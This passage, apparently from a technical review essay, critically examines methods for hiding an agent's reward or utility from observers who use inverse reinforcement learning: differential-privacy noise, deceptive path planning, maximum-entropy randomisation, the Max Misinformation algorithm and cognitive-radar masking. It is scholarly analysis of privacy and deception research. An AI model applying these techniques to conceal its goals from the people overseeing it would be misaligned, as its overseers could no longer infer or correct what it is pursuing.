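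Stricter privacy caused much larger losses. At ε = 0.1, the average loss was 108%; a loss above 100% is possible because most rewards are negative. Raising the goal's reward from 5 to 50 cut the loss at the same ε to 1.5%.

This result matches a guideline for designing rewards. Let g be the gap between the lowest-valued goal entry and the highest-valued entry that is not a goal. The chance that the goals still have the highest rewards after the noise is at most

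Pr[Z < g/(σ√2)]

where Z is a standard normal variable. The same formula applies to entries that the agents should avoid, with g as the gap between the highest of them and the lowest of the rest. An owner who wants goals and dangers to remain recognisable can widen these gaps, and one who wants them to change can narrow them.

For the goal worth 5, the limit is 62.6% at ε = 0.1 and 99.6% at ε = 1. (These figures fit b = 1. The stated value, b = 2, would give about 56% and 91%.) But the formula compares the goal with only one other entry, and each agent's table in this grid has 1,279 others, all with the same reward. The chance that the goal stays above all of them is only about 0.3% at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 1. An owner can therefore take a low limit as a sign that the goal probably won't keep the highest reward, but can't rely on a high limit to show that it will.

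A second guideline is a formula for how large ε must be to keep the largest expected error in the joint reward below a chosen level. It is far too cautious for large tables. To keep that error below 4 in this grid, with b = 1 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an ε of about 49, although 1.3 is enough. An owner who followed it would needlessly give up nearly all the privacy.

### An example with three sites

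Suppose a vehicle can move between a depot, a bridge and a swamp, reaching any of them in one step. Its reward per step is 5 at the depot, 4 at the bridge and −5 at the swamp, so the best policy is to go to the depot and stay. The owner adds noise with σ = 2.52, which corresponds to ε = 1 with b = 1 and δ = 0.01. Two possible draws are:

| Reward used for planning | Depot | Bridge | Swamp | Best site |
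|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | 4 | −5 | Depot |
| Noise of +1.2, −0.8 and +2.1 | 6.2 | 3.2 | −2.9 | Depot |
| Noise of −1.5, +0.9 and −0.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | −5.4 | Bridge |

With the first draw, every number changes but the vehicle behaves as before. With the second, it goes to the bridge and earns a true reward of 4 per step instead of 5, so the noise added for privacy reduces its true reward by about 20%.

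The best site changes from the depot to the bridge when the bridge's noise exceeds the depot's by more than 1, which happens 39% of the time. The swamp overtakes the depot only when its noise exceeds the depot's by more than 10, which happens about 0.3% of the time. If the owner raised the depot's reward to 14, the bridge would be as unlikely to overtake it as the swamp is now.

### Do hidden values hide the preferences?

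Chirra and colleagues object to using differential privacy for rewards at all, for two reasons. First, as in the corridor example, many rewards explain the same behaviour, so an observer doesn't need the exact one. Second, two rewards that are close in value may rank all policies the same way. Making such rewards hard to tell apart doesn't hide the ranking, which may be what the owner wanted to keep private.

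One reply is that the guarantee holds however the observer measures success. It limits what anyone can infer from the policy, including rankings, by IRL or any other method and with any amount of computing power. Differential privacy makes any given policy almost equally likely under two adjacent rewards, though Chirra and colleagues describe it as making nearby rewards return the same policy. If two adjacent rewards rank the sites differently, the observer will have trouble telling which ranking is true.

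The limitation is that all this applies only to rewards that are close together. Suppose an observer of the vehicle has narrowed the true reward down to two equally likely candidates. With σ = 2.52, the best possible accuracy depends on how far apart they are:

| What the observer wants to know | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the depot is worth 5 or 6, with the other rewards known | 58% |
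| Whether the depot is worth 5 and the bridge 4, or the reverse | 61% |
| Whether the depot is worth 5 and the swamp −5, or the reverse | 99.7% |

So the noise hides a ranking when the preference is slight, but it does almost nothing to hide one when the preference is strong, because every adjacent reward then gives the same ranking. The objection from Chirra and colleagues holds for strong preferences, which are probably the ones most owners care about.

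A larger b would protect stronger preferences, but it would also interfere with planning. If an observer knows that a goal is in one of two places and has no reason to favour either, the best guess is the place with the higher noisy reward. This guess is right with probability Pr[Z < g/(σ√2)], the same expression as in the guideline for keeping goals recognisable. Anything that helps the planner find the goal in the noisy table therefore equally helps an observer who sees the table.

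An observer who sees only the policy may do just as well, but no better. In the grid at ε = 0.1, the agents lose 1.5% of their return when the goal is worth 50. To lose so little, they must still go to the corner and mostly stay there, so anyone watching can see where the goal is without running IRL. When the goal is worth 5, the observer's accuracy is at most 62.6%, but the agents lose more than their entire return.

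### Tests against an observer

Benvenuti and colleagues present IRL as the threat but don't test their method against it. The only adversary they simulate watches a vehicle fly towards a target through a 20×20 set of waypoints. It measures the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, assumes a ballistic path and predicts where the flight will end. They count the target as found when the prediction is within 0.7 km of it for three time steps in a row.

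Without noise, the adversary found the target when the vehicle was 101.5 km away. At ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer before the adversary found the target. By then the privacy guarantee no longer applied, because the owner switched the noise off at 80 km and flew straight to the target. Benvenuti and colleagues call their results a worst case because the adversary knew when the vehicle would arrive, which a real adversary would not know. But the adversary also assumed the wrong kind of path. An observer who had a list of likely targets, or who had watched earlier flights, might do better.

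Chirra and colleagues ran IRL, but the only differentially private method they tested was functional noise, which is added during training. The rewards that IRL recovered from the resulting policies had average EPIC distances of 0.58 to 0.67 from the true rewards, where 0.71 means no correlation. The noise hid the rewards nearly as well as the best of their own misleading policies did. These results give little support to their claim that noise can't hide a reward, and they don't show how well noise added before planning would work.

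Benvenuti and Matthew Hale, who worked on both of the noise methods above, have since studied how to deceive an adversary. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) argues that making an adversary uncertain may not be enough. For example, someone watching a person's car could still predict when the house will be empty without knowing the exact times of departure and return. This time the simulated adversary uses IRL, with three different algorithms.

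## Hiding a reward by random or misleading behaviour

Rangers in a wildlife reserve have to patrol where the animals are, so poachers can find the animals by watching the patrols. Chirra and colleagues use this example to argue for deception. The rangers plan with the true reward instead of a noisy one, but choose routes that make it hard to infer. J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who wrote about military deception, distinguished between hiding the truth and showing something false. Rangers can hide the truth by varying their routes so that no site stands out, which leaves the poachers uncertain. To show something false, they can spend time at a site with few animals so that the poachers believe it has many.

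### One journey with several possible destinations

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods of hiding an agent's true reward during a single journey. The observer has a list of candidate rewards and tries to work out which one the agent is pursuing. In one example, an escort driver in Paris has three possible destinations, all known to the observer. IRL would instead have to consider every possible reward, but it would normally have many journeys to learn from.

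Both methods measure how far a journey departs from the best route to each destination. At every step, they subtract the value of the best available action from the value of the chosen one, then add up the results. If the total is −2 for one destination and 0 for another, and both seemed equally likely at the start, the second is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as probable under a simple model of the observer.

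The ambiguity method uses these probabilities to choose each step.

1. Keep only the actions that don't lead away from the true destination.
2. For each remaining action, compute the probabilities that the observer would assign to the destinations after seeing it.
3. Leave out any false destination that the action would move away from.
4. Take the action that makes the remaining probabilities as even as possible, which means the highest entropy.

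Without step 3, the agent zigzags as it tries to keep every destination plausible. With step 3, it first heads somewhere between all three destinations, then between two of them, and finally towards the true one.

The irrationality method scores each action by a weighted sum of its value under the true reward and a measure of irrationality. Irrationality is high when the agent's path so far is a poor route to every destination. A larger weight on irrationality makes the agent wander more.

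Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 40 path-planning maps and ten maps of the game Pacman. The observer was an algorithm that assumed the behaviour was honest. At nine points along each path, they subtracted the probability it gave the true goal from the probability it gave the most likely false goal, then averaged the results. A positive score means that, on average, the observer rated a false goal as more likely than the true one.

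| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, weight 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, higher weight | −0.009 |

Even the most deceptive agent only brought the true goal about level with the best false one. It also paid heavily for this, since some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest ones. The ambiguity method had shorter paths. (The paper gives the higher weight as 0.5 in the design and 0.6 in the results.)

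In a second test, 69 people recruited online guessed the destination after seeing 25%, 50% or 75% of a path. They knew that the agent might be trying to fool them. Their guesses were close to random at 25%, and less accurate than the algorithm's even when the agent was honest. Early in the path, they tended to favour a false destination for the honest agent too, presumably because they suspected a trick. With three possible destinations, the ambiguity method had stopped helping by 75%, when people identified its destination slightly more often than the honest agent's. The method worked better with five possible destinations.

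### Acting as randomly as the job allows

Rangers patrol the same reserve for months, so hiding one journey is not enough. Chirra and colleagues point out that if every journey ends at the goal, an observer who sees several can find the goal without any inference. The rangers could instead randomise the whole patrol plan.

In 2006, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy randomisation in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*. The method sets a minimum expected return and takes the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach it. Chirra and colleagues describe it as a way to keep rewards private, but Paruchuri and colleagues designed it to make the next action hard to predict, even for an adversary who already knew the policy. A drone watching over food convoys, for example, is safer if attackers can't tell which way it will turn. As the proof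 by Chirra and colleagues shows, a policy can make the next action hard to predict without keeping the reward secret.

For example, suppose rangers visit one of three sites each day, and a visit is worth 3 at the waterhole, 2 at the grove and 1 at the ridge, according to how many animals live there. If the rangers require an average value of at least 2.32, the most random plan that achieves this visits each site with probability proportional to exp(c × value), with c = 0.5.

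| Plan | Waterhole | Grove | Ridge | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 2.32 |
| Best site mixed with uniform choice | 54.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 2.32 |

Poachers who learn the probabilities of the maximum-entropy plan can take their logarithms, which are −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68. These values reveal the full order of the sites, and the equal gaps between them show that the grove's reward is exactly halfway between those of the other two. The non-random plan reveals only that the waterhole is best. The poachers therefore learn more about the reward when the rangers randomise, because the rangers then choose every site and choose the better ones more often.

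The last row mixes the best plan with a uniformly random one. This is one of the faster approximations that Paruchuri and colleagues developed because they thought the exact problem might take too long to solve. The mixed plan is less random than the maximum-entropy plan with the same average value, but it hides the order of the grove and the ridge, which the maximum-entropy plan reveals.

### Why maximum entropy reveals the ranking

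Chirra and colleagues prove in three steps that the same leak occurs in sequential problems, where one action affects what the agent can do later.

1. Maximising entropy subject to a minimum return is equivalent to maximising entropy plus c times the return, for some number c. This works because entropy is a concave function of the occupancy measure (the 2006 paper states that it is not), so a standard result of convex optimisation lets a weighted term replace the constraint. If the minimum is higher than the return of a uniformly random policy, c is positive.
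2. The randomised policy is therefore the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward c·r, where r is the true reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes exactly this kind of behaviour. Given the policy's occupancy measure, it returns a reward r̃ that has the same maximum-entropy optimum.
3. A theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that if c·r and r̃ produce the same policy in this way, they rank all policies identically. Multiplying by c doesn't affect the ranking, so r and r̃ rank all policies identically too.

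The number c plays the role of 1/α in the noisy choice model, where α is the amount of noise. Rangers who accept a lower return make c smaller and the policy noisier, but as long as c stays positive, the observer can still recover the ranking without knowing c or the minimum return.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the exact occupancy measure, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It also requires that every state be reachable and that the observer's behavioural model match the way the agent plans. An observer can easily meet this last condition by accident, because maximum causal entropy IRL is the usual choice. The recovered reward can still differ from the true one by potential shaping, as in the corridor example.

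Real poachers see a limited number of patrols. In the three-site example, they would need to see about 80 before the waterhole's expected lead over the grove reached two standard errors. If the rangers accepted an average value of 2.07, the probabilities would be 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, and the poachers would need to see about 2,300 patrols. A low minimum return therefore provides some protection in practice, although the theorem holds for both plans.

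Chirra and colleagues also bound the error from limited data. After n demonstrations, the chance of an error larger than d in the estimated distribution over policies is at most on the order of exp(|Π| − nd²), where |Π| is the number of policies. This bound is too loose to be useful. A 5×5 grid with four actions has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies, and the bound doesn't fall below 1 until there are about that many demonstrations.

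In their experiments, they gave ten demonstrations to IQ-Learn, an IRL method that works well with little data, in three of the environments described below. Policies trained on the recovered rewards did almost as well as optimal ones, even when the minimum return was very low. Each demonstration contains many decisions, and an observer who only wants a good policy doesn't have to rank every mediocre policy correctly.

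### Max Misinformation

Chirra and colleagues conclude that the agent should show something false. Their Max Misinformation algorithm uses a second reward, the anti-reward r⁻, which favours behaviour unlike the best policy. It then solves

maximise E_π[r⁻] subject to E_π[r] ≥ E_min

where E_π is the expected return under policy π and E_min is the minimum return that the owner will accept. If the transition probabilities are known, this is a linear program. Otherwise, the algorithm trains on c·r + r⁻ and adjusts c. It raises c if the true return is too low and lowers it if there is return to spare.

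Suppose the anti-reward in the reserve is 1 for the grove and 0 elsewhere. With the same minimum average value of 2.32, the best solution sends 68% of patrols to the grove and 32% to the waterhole. An observer who applies the usual IRL model wrongly concludes that the grove is the most valuable site, and the rangers lose no more value than they did under the maximum-entropy plan. But this deception requires the rangers to accept a fairly large loss, because any plan with an average value above 2.5 has to send more than half of the patrols to the waterhole.

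One way to choose the anti-reward in larger problems is to compare occupancy measures. This method starts with a random policy, gives high anti-reward to the states and actions that this policy visits more than the best policy does, finds the best policy for that anti-reward, and repeats. Chirra and colleagues tried eight versions that measure the distance between occupancy measures differently, and none was best in every case.

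The other approach, called trajectory-based, sets r⁻(s, a) = −log π*(a | s), where π* is close to the optimal policy but gives every action a nonzero probability. Actions that π* rarely takes therefore have a high anti-reward.

This second choice has a flaw that the paper does not discuss. Chirra and colleagues suggest computing π* by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. In that case, log π*(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α, where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Substituting gives

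r⁻(s, a) = −(r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))/α.

The expression in brackets is the true reward with potential shaping, using V as the potential, so the anti-reward is equivalent to the true reward with its sign reversed. In the paper's small example, the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 and the anti-rewards are 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. Each anti-reward equals 6.15 minus twice the reward.

Maximising this anti-reward means minimising the true return, which the constraint keeps from falling below E_min. Every policy with a return of exactly E_min is therefore equally good. One of them is the maximum-entropy policy, which the same paper proves to be leaky. If the software solved the optimisation exactly, whether the result protected the reward would depend on how the software broke ties. The occupancy-based versions don't generally have this problem.

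### Results against ordinary IRL

Chirra and colleagues used four kinds of environment:

- Frozen Lake, here with holes that trap the agent and a random reward between 0 and 1 in every other cell.
- Four Rooms, a grid divided by walls, where the reward of a cell depends on a security value for its room.
- Random decision problems with 28 to 40 states.
- A cyber security task in which an administrator switches between network configurations, some harder to attack than others.

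The observer ran maximum causal entropy IRL on the exact occupancy measure. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards, followed by their EPIC distance. Better protection means a correlation near 0 and a distance near 0.71.

| Environment | Maximum-entropy randomisation | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based (Wasserstein distance) |
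|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.98 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.77 / 0.33 |
| Frozen Lake, 5×5 | 0.90 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0.64 | 0.46 / 0.52 |
| Frozen Lake, 10×10 | 0.56 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.61 |
| Four Rooms, 9×9 | 0.77 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.69 | 0.16 / 0.64 |
| Four Rooms, 13×13 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 / 0.70 | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.51 |

Max Misinformation hid the reward better than randomisation in the first five rows. The rollout test, which trains a new policy on the recovered reward and measures its true return, showed the same difference. The observer's policy was close to optimal against randomisation but had a clearly lower return against Max Misinformation. The observer did better as the minimum return rose, so an owner can accept a lower return to hide the reward better. This is an advantage over functional noise, whose returns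 are erratic.

By the theorem, the policy in the randomisation column reveals the true ranking, so its EPIC distance in the grids should be close to 0, but it is 0.52 in the larger Four Rooms maps. The IRL software probably failed to find an accurate reward there. If so, part of the distance in the Max Misinformation columns may also come from weak IRL rather than deception. The first row is the most convincing, because IRL recovered the randomised agent's reward almost perfectly but still had trouble with the misleading agent's.

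In the cyber security row, randomisation protects the reward best by both measures, although Chirra and colleagues write that their algorithm won in every environment. The two measures may be misleading here. Each configuration has a protection level that affects the reward, but the administrator can't control it when switching. Behaviour therefore reveals little or nothing about that part of the reward, and a recovered reward can get it badly wrong while still ranking the configurations correctly. Such errors don't affect the rollout test, and by that test randomisation leaked information about the reward here too.

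The trajectory-based version looks best in all the grids, but its ties make this result hard to interpret. In a separate comparison on random problems, its correlation was 0.30 instead of 0.58. Different settings or a different choice among equally good solutions could explain the gap.

Misleading behaviour can also be predictable. Chirra and colleagues note that Max Misinformation produces deterministic policies, which would let poachers work out where the rangers will be next. They tested two remedies. One prepares several misleading policies with different anti-rewards and picks one at random before each run, which keeps the guaranteed minimum return. The other adds noise to each action choice, which takes less computation but can push the return slightly below the minimum. Both protected the reward about as well as the original algorithm.

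### Observers who suspect a trick

Plain IRL treats misleading behaviour as if it were aimed at the reward. Chirra and colleagues therefore added two observers who know that the agent visits some places only to deceive. Both divide the agent's occupancy measure into clusters, assuming that some contain valuable states and others contain decoys. One observer runs IRL on a random cluster, and the other runs it on the cluster where the agent spends the most time. Chirra and colleagues tested each observer against Max Misinformation in two of the four environments, and both did worse than plain IRL.

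This is weak evidence of security because neither observer makes much use of the suspicion. In the reserve, the second observer would pick the grove, which is what the rangers want. A more capable observer would run the rangers' algorithm on each possible reward and keep those that lead to the observed patrols. Chirra and colleagues did not test this attack.

How well it would work depends on what the rangers keep secret. Suppose the poachers know that the three sites are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and they see 68% of patrols at the grove and 32% at the waterhole. If they also know that the anti-reward always favours the second-best site, they can deduce that the grove is worth 2, the waterhole 3 and the remaining site 1.

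Now suppose that they know the minimum of 2.32 but not how the rangers chose the anti-reward. Three of the six possible orders would give an average below 2.32, so the poachers can reject them. A fourth would give 2.68, which is also unlikely, because the algorithm gives up as much return as it can. That leaves two:

| Possible order, best first | Average value of the observed patrols |
|---|---|
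| Waterhole, grove, ridge | 2.32 |
| Grove, ridge, waterhole | 2.36 |

The poachers would need thousands of patrols to tell these apart reliably. Until then, they can't know whether the waterhole has the most animals or the fewest. Max Misinformation could therefore still offer some protection against an observer who knows the algorithm and the minimum return, as long as the choice of anti-reward is secret and hard to guess. The random mixture of several misleading policies might help, although Chirra and colleagues proposed it for a different reason.

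The poachers can copy the rangers even if the anti-reward is secret. If they visit the sites in the same proportions, they find an average value of at least 2.32, or 77% of the maximum, without inferring anything. Chirra and colleagues mention this guarantee when they explain why plain IRL is a strong strategy for the observer. The guarantee applies to any method that ensures a minimum return for its owner.

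Kim and colleagues' deception methods lose much less return. Diversionary deception aims to make the observer wrong about the goal states in any way, targeted deception to make the observer believe in a particular false goal, and equivocal deception to make a real and a false goal seem equally likely. Kim and colleagues add a term to the planning problem that shifts the occupancy measure towards the chosen aim. This can work against all three of their IRL algorithms because each one fits the average features of the observed behaviour, which the occupancy measure determines. In simulations of network defence, the policies misled the observer and kept at least 98% of the optimal return. But someone who copied such a policy in the same environment would earn the same return, so this deception is useful only for hiding the goal, not how to achieve it.

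Observers may also learn from experience, as when poachers follow a patrol to an empty site and find out that it was a decoy. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the ambiguity method of Liu and colleagues against such an observer over 400 journeys with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network initially trained on honest paths. It predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each journey and was then updated with the true goal. The ambiguity method worked well at first, but it kept taking much the same path, and by the end the observer recognised the goal early in the journey.

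Cao and colleagues propose an agent that changes its behaviour after every journey and tries to anticipate how the observer will learn. It hid the true goal better throughout, but its paths were slightly longer. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer predicted. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the new agent. The new agent also needs to see the observer's prediction after each journey, which poachers, for example, would be unlikely to share with rangers.

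## A radar that hides its goals from an adversary

Unlike poachers, who can only watch the patrols, a drone that a radar is tracking can provoke responses by changing how it flies. It can then measure how the radar adapts and infer what the radar is trying to achieve. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how the radar can make this inference harder. The radar is "cognitive", meaning that it adapts its signal to the target by maximising a utility, which plays the role of the reward. An adversary who knew the utility could predict the radar's settings and jam it more effectively. To prevent this, the radar chooses responses that mislead IRL, a defence the researchers call inverse-inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives the current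 version of the method.

In each round, the drone decides how erratically to move in each direction, and the radar decides how precisely to measure each direction. The radar has a limited budget, so erratic movement times precision, summed over all directions, can't exceed a fixed amount. The drone knows the budget because it knows its own manoeuvres, and in the simplest version it also sees the radar's responses exactly. Each round is a separate choice, so unlike the rangers' problem, this one has no Markov decision process and no policy to disguise.

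### Testing whether choices fit any utility

The adversary's method comes from revealed preference theory, which economists developed to study shoppers. Prices correspond to the drone's manoeuvres and purchases to the radar's precision. Suppose a shopper has 6 to spend on two goods. The prices are 1 and 2 on the first day, and 2 and 1 on the second. Two shoppers respond as follows, with each purchase giving the amounts of the two goods:

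| Shopper | First purchase | Second purchase | Cost of each purchase at the other day's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 9 |
| Bob | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | 3 |

Ann's choices are consistent. On each day she bought more of the cheaper good, and she couldn't have afforded the other day's purchase. Bob spent 6 on the first day, when his second-day purchase would have cost 3. If he always prefers more to less, he must like (0, 3) better than (3, 0). His choice on the second day implies the opposite, so no utility function explains both choices.

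Afriat's theorem, from 1967, turns this reasoning into a test for any number of goods and observations. Let c_k be the prices in observation k and x_k the purchase, and assume that the shopper spends the whole budget. Some utility that increases with every good explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers u_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of observations k and s,

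u_s − u_k ≤ λ_k · c_k·(x_s − x_k).

Here u_k is the utility of purchase k, and λ_k is how much utility one more unit of money would have brought. The right-hand side is the extra cost of purchase s at the prices of observation k, converted into utility. If s were better than k by more than that, the shopper should have bought something closer to s.

For Ann, the extra cost is 9 − 6 = 3 both ways. Her inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ 3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ 3λ₂, and setting u₁ = u₂ and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfies both. For Bob, it is 3 − 6 = −3 both ways. Adding his two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

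A linear program can check the inequalities for longer records. If they have a solution, they usually have many, and each one gives the adversary a utility that fits:

Û(x) = min over k of {u_k + λ_k · c_k·(x − x_k)}.

Together these solutions form the adversary's feasible set. Any increasing transformation of one of these utilities explains the same choices. Krishnamurthy notes that analysts who want a single answer can take a point near the centre of the set.

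### Lowering the margin of the true utility

The radar has access to its own utility, so it can calculate by how much that utility passes the adversary's test. It inserts the true values of u_k and λ_k into Afriat's inequalities and computes the gap between the two sides of each. The feasibility margin measures how far the gaps would have to shrink before the true utility failed. (The papers differ on whether the largest or the smallest gap counts, but all gaps are equal in the example below.) Pattanayak and colleagues argue that a utility with a large margin is a high-confidence estimate for the adversary, so the radar should make its true utility pass only narrowly.

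Suppose the radar measures two directions and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the two precisions. With Ann's prices and budget, its best responses are the same as Ann's purchases, each with a utility of 2 + 1 = 3. One more unit of budget would be worth 1/4, so each gap is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the margin is also 0.75.

The radar then picks a masking coefficient η between 0 and 1. Among all responses within the budget, it takes those that lose the least utility while keeping the margin at or below (1 − η) times the original. There is no masking at η = 0 and the most at η = 1. (One passage in the 2022 paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula and the 2025 monograph agree.) In the example, the radar responds less and less to the drone's manoeuvres as η increases:

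| η | First response | Second response | Margin | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 0.75 | 0% |
| 0.25 | (3.5, 1.25) | (1.25, 3.5) | 0.56 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | (3, 1.5) | (1.5, 3) | 0.38 | 1.4% |
| 0.75 | (2.5, 1.75) | (1.75, 2.5) | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 | 5.7% |

In these figures, λ_k stays at 1/4, its value for the best responses, as in *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022). The first reductions in the margin lower utility only slightly because utility is nearly flat around its maximum. Halving the margin lowers utility by 1.4%, and removing the other half lowers it by another 4.3%.

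A deliberately worse response can still pass the test because Afriat's inequalities compare the observed responses only with each other. At η = 0.5, the first response is (3, 1.5), although the radar would have preferred (4, 1). Since (4, 1) is no longer among the observed responses, they are still consistent with the true utility.

### What the simulations measured

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four precision values per round. They also simulated a radar that divides its beam among four targets, where the adversary knows the utility and tries to infer the radar's limit on total beam intensity. The radar's loss rose with η in both tasks, and they conclude that small losses greatly confuse the adversary.

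Their plots show the radar's loss against η, which they treat as the adversary's loss. But η is a setting that the radar chooses. They don't run the adversary's algorithm to the end and measure how far its recovered utility is from the true one, as Chirra and colleagues did for the misleading policies. The plots therefore show how much the radar loses for a given reduction in margin, but not how much the adversary loses.

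The researchers also report that a utility equal to the sum of the squared precisions needs about a tenth as much perturbation as the sum of square roots. This comparison is doubtful because their algorithm assumes a concave utility, one with diminishing returns, while squares have increasing returns. Suppose the budget is 1 and the same direction has the lowest price in two rounds, 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The best precision rises from 1 to 2, so the utility rises by 3, from 1 to 4. Afriat's inequality allows a rise of only 2, so the true utility fails the test even before the radar masks anything.

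The companion paper gives numerical losses for an adversary who sees the responses with random noise. This adversary runs a statistical test for whether the radar maximises any utility. The test's significance level limits how often it wrongly rejects a radar that does. The masking radar balances its loss of utility against the probability that its true utility fails the test. A larger weight on this probability makes it sacrifice more:

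| Weight on failing the test | Probability, 5% level | Radar's loss, 5% level | Probability, 20% level | Radar's loss, 20% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.4 |

At the 5% level, the loss falls in the last row even though the weight is ten times higher. This couldn't happen with an exact solution, so the search probably stopped at a local optimum, which is all the algorithm is guaranteed to find.

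The probabilities also overstate how often the radar would fool the adversary. They are calculated for a test of the true utility, which the adversary doesn't know. The adversary's actual test uses whichever utility fits best, so it rejects less often. Pattanayak and colleagues write that as the weight grows, the radar's response becomes the same in every round. A constant response passes Afriat's test, since all the u_k can be equal. Their theorem then implies that the adversary's test, at the 5% level, rejects this radar at most 5% of the time, even if the probability in the table reaches 100%.

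The adversary could observe very little in any case. The simulation had 20 rounds and three directions, with manoeuvre values between 1 and 4. If all three values are 2.5, the best precision in each direction is 0.13, but the noise in the adversary's measurements has a standard deviation of 0.45.

### When the radar misjudges the probes

The radar needs to know the drone's manoeuvres to calculate how much to deviate. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if it knows them only roughly. In their version, the adversary's probes set the radar's utility in each round, and the radar hides its budget by slightly overspending. In a simulation with 100 rounds and six waveform components, the necessary overspending increased as η rose from 0.05 to 0.95.

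They then assume that the radar's estimate of each round's utility contains a random error. A sample-complexity result, which relates the chance of failure to the number of rounds K, gives

Pr[margin misses its target] ≤ Pr[Z < A/√T]^K

where Z is a standard normal variable, T is the variance of the error summed over all directions, and A combines several constants that depend on the utilities and the budget. If A = √T, the probability on the right is 0.84 for one round and about 3 in 100 million for 100 rounds.

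The bound gets weaker as the error shrinks, when it should get stronger, because a smaller error makes A/√T larger if A is fixed. If the standard deviation of the error falls to a quarter, the bound for 100 rounds rises to 99.7%. With no error it reaches 100%, although a radar that knows the probes exactly can always meet its target.

The proof also uses the total variance of the error over all directions where it needs the variance along one direction, which makes the bound too small. If the error is equally large in each of the six directions, correcting this step raises the bound from 3 in 100 million to about 49%. The result therefore gives an owner little reason to expect masking to work with only rough knowledge of the probes.

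### Does a low margin hide the utility?

A low margin doesn't exclude the true utility from the feasible set. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2021) illustrates this with a feasible set that shifts until the true utility, once near the centre, is close to the edge. An adversary who picks a central utility would then pick a wrong one.

In the two-round example, the set shrinks but its centre doesn't move. Ann's original choices require u₂ − u₁ to lie between −3λ₂ and 3λ₁. At η = 0.5 the limits are −1.5λ₂ and 1.5λ₁. The true values, with u₁ = u₂ and λ₁ = λ₂, are in the middle of both ranges. An adversary who takes the centre therefore gets the same Û, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any ranking, even at η = 1. With 50 irregular manoeuvres the set might well shift, but the masking rule doesn't require it to.

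The margin also depends on the units of utility. Doubling the true utility leaves its ranking of responses unchanged, but at η = 0.5 the doubled utility has a margin of 0.75, the same as the true utility had without masking. The adversary can therefore infer little from a low margin until it has chosen a common scale for all candidate utilities.

Masking is more effective against an adversary who considers only a few standard utilities. At η = 0.5, the radar's responses, (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 3), are the ones an honest radar would choose to maximise the product of the two precisions. Krishnamurthy describes utilities of this form, called Cobb-Douglas, as widely used for allocating resources. An adversary who trusted the responses could easily conclude that the radar maximises the product, and reject the sum of square roots because (3, 1.5) doesn't maximise it.

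At η = 1, the radar responds as an honest radar would if its utility were the smaller of the two precisions. Pattanayak and colleagues write that no utility can explain the responses under the strongest masking, but in this example this utility does. The radar still appears to be maximising a utility, although the adversary can't tell which one it really maximises.

An adversary who expects masking could look near the edge of the feasible set, but this alone wouldn't narrow the search much. With 50 rounds, the set has 100 unknowns and 2,450 inequalities, so a huge variety of utilities lie near its edge. As with the rangers, a better attack would be to run the masking algorithm on each plausible utility, here with different values of η. In the example, an honest product radar and a masked square-root radar would both match the observed responses. The drone could then try new manoeuvres to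 tell them apart, which the poachers couldn't do.

Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know about the masking, and don't test one that does. They say this assumption is consistent with other research on electronic countermeasures. They raised the informed adversary as an open question in 2021. In their 2022 paper, they consider a game in which the adversary moves first and the radar responds, but they call it ill-posed because it may not have a unique equilibrium without randomisation, and leave it to future work. Testing the defence against one particular informed adversary wouldn't require an equilibrium. Pattanayak and colleagues also extend masking to other IRL algorithms that return a set of utilities, for cases where the radar knows which algorithm the adversary uses.

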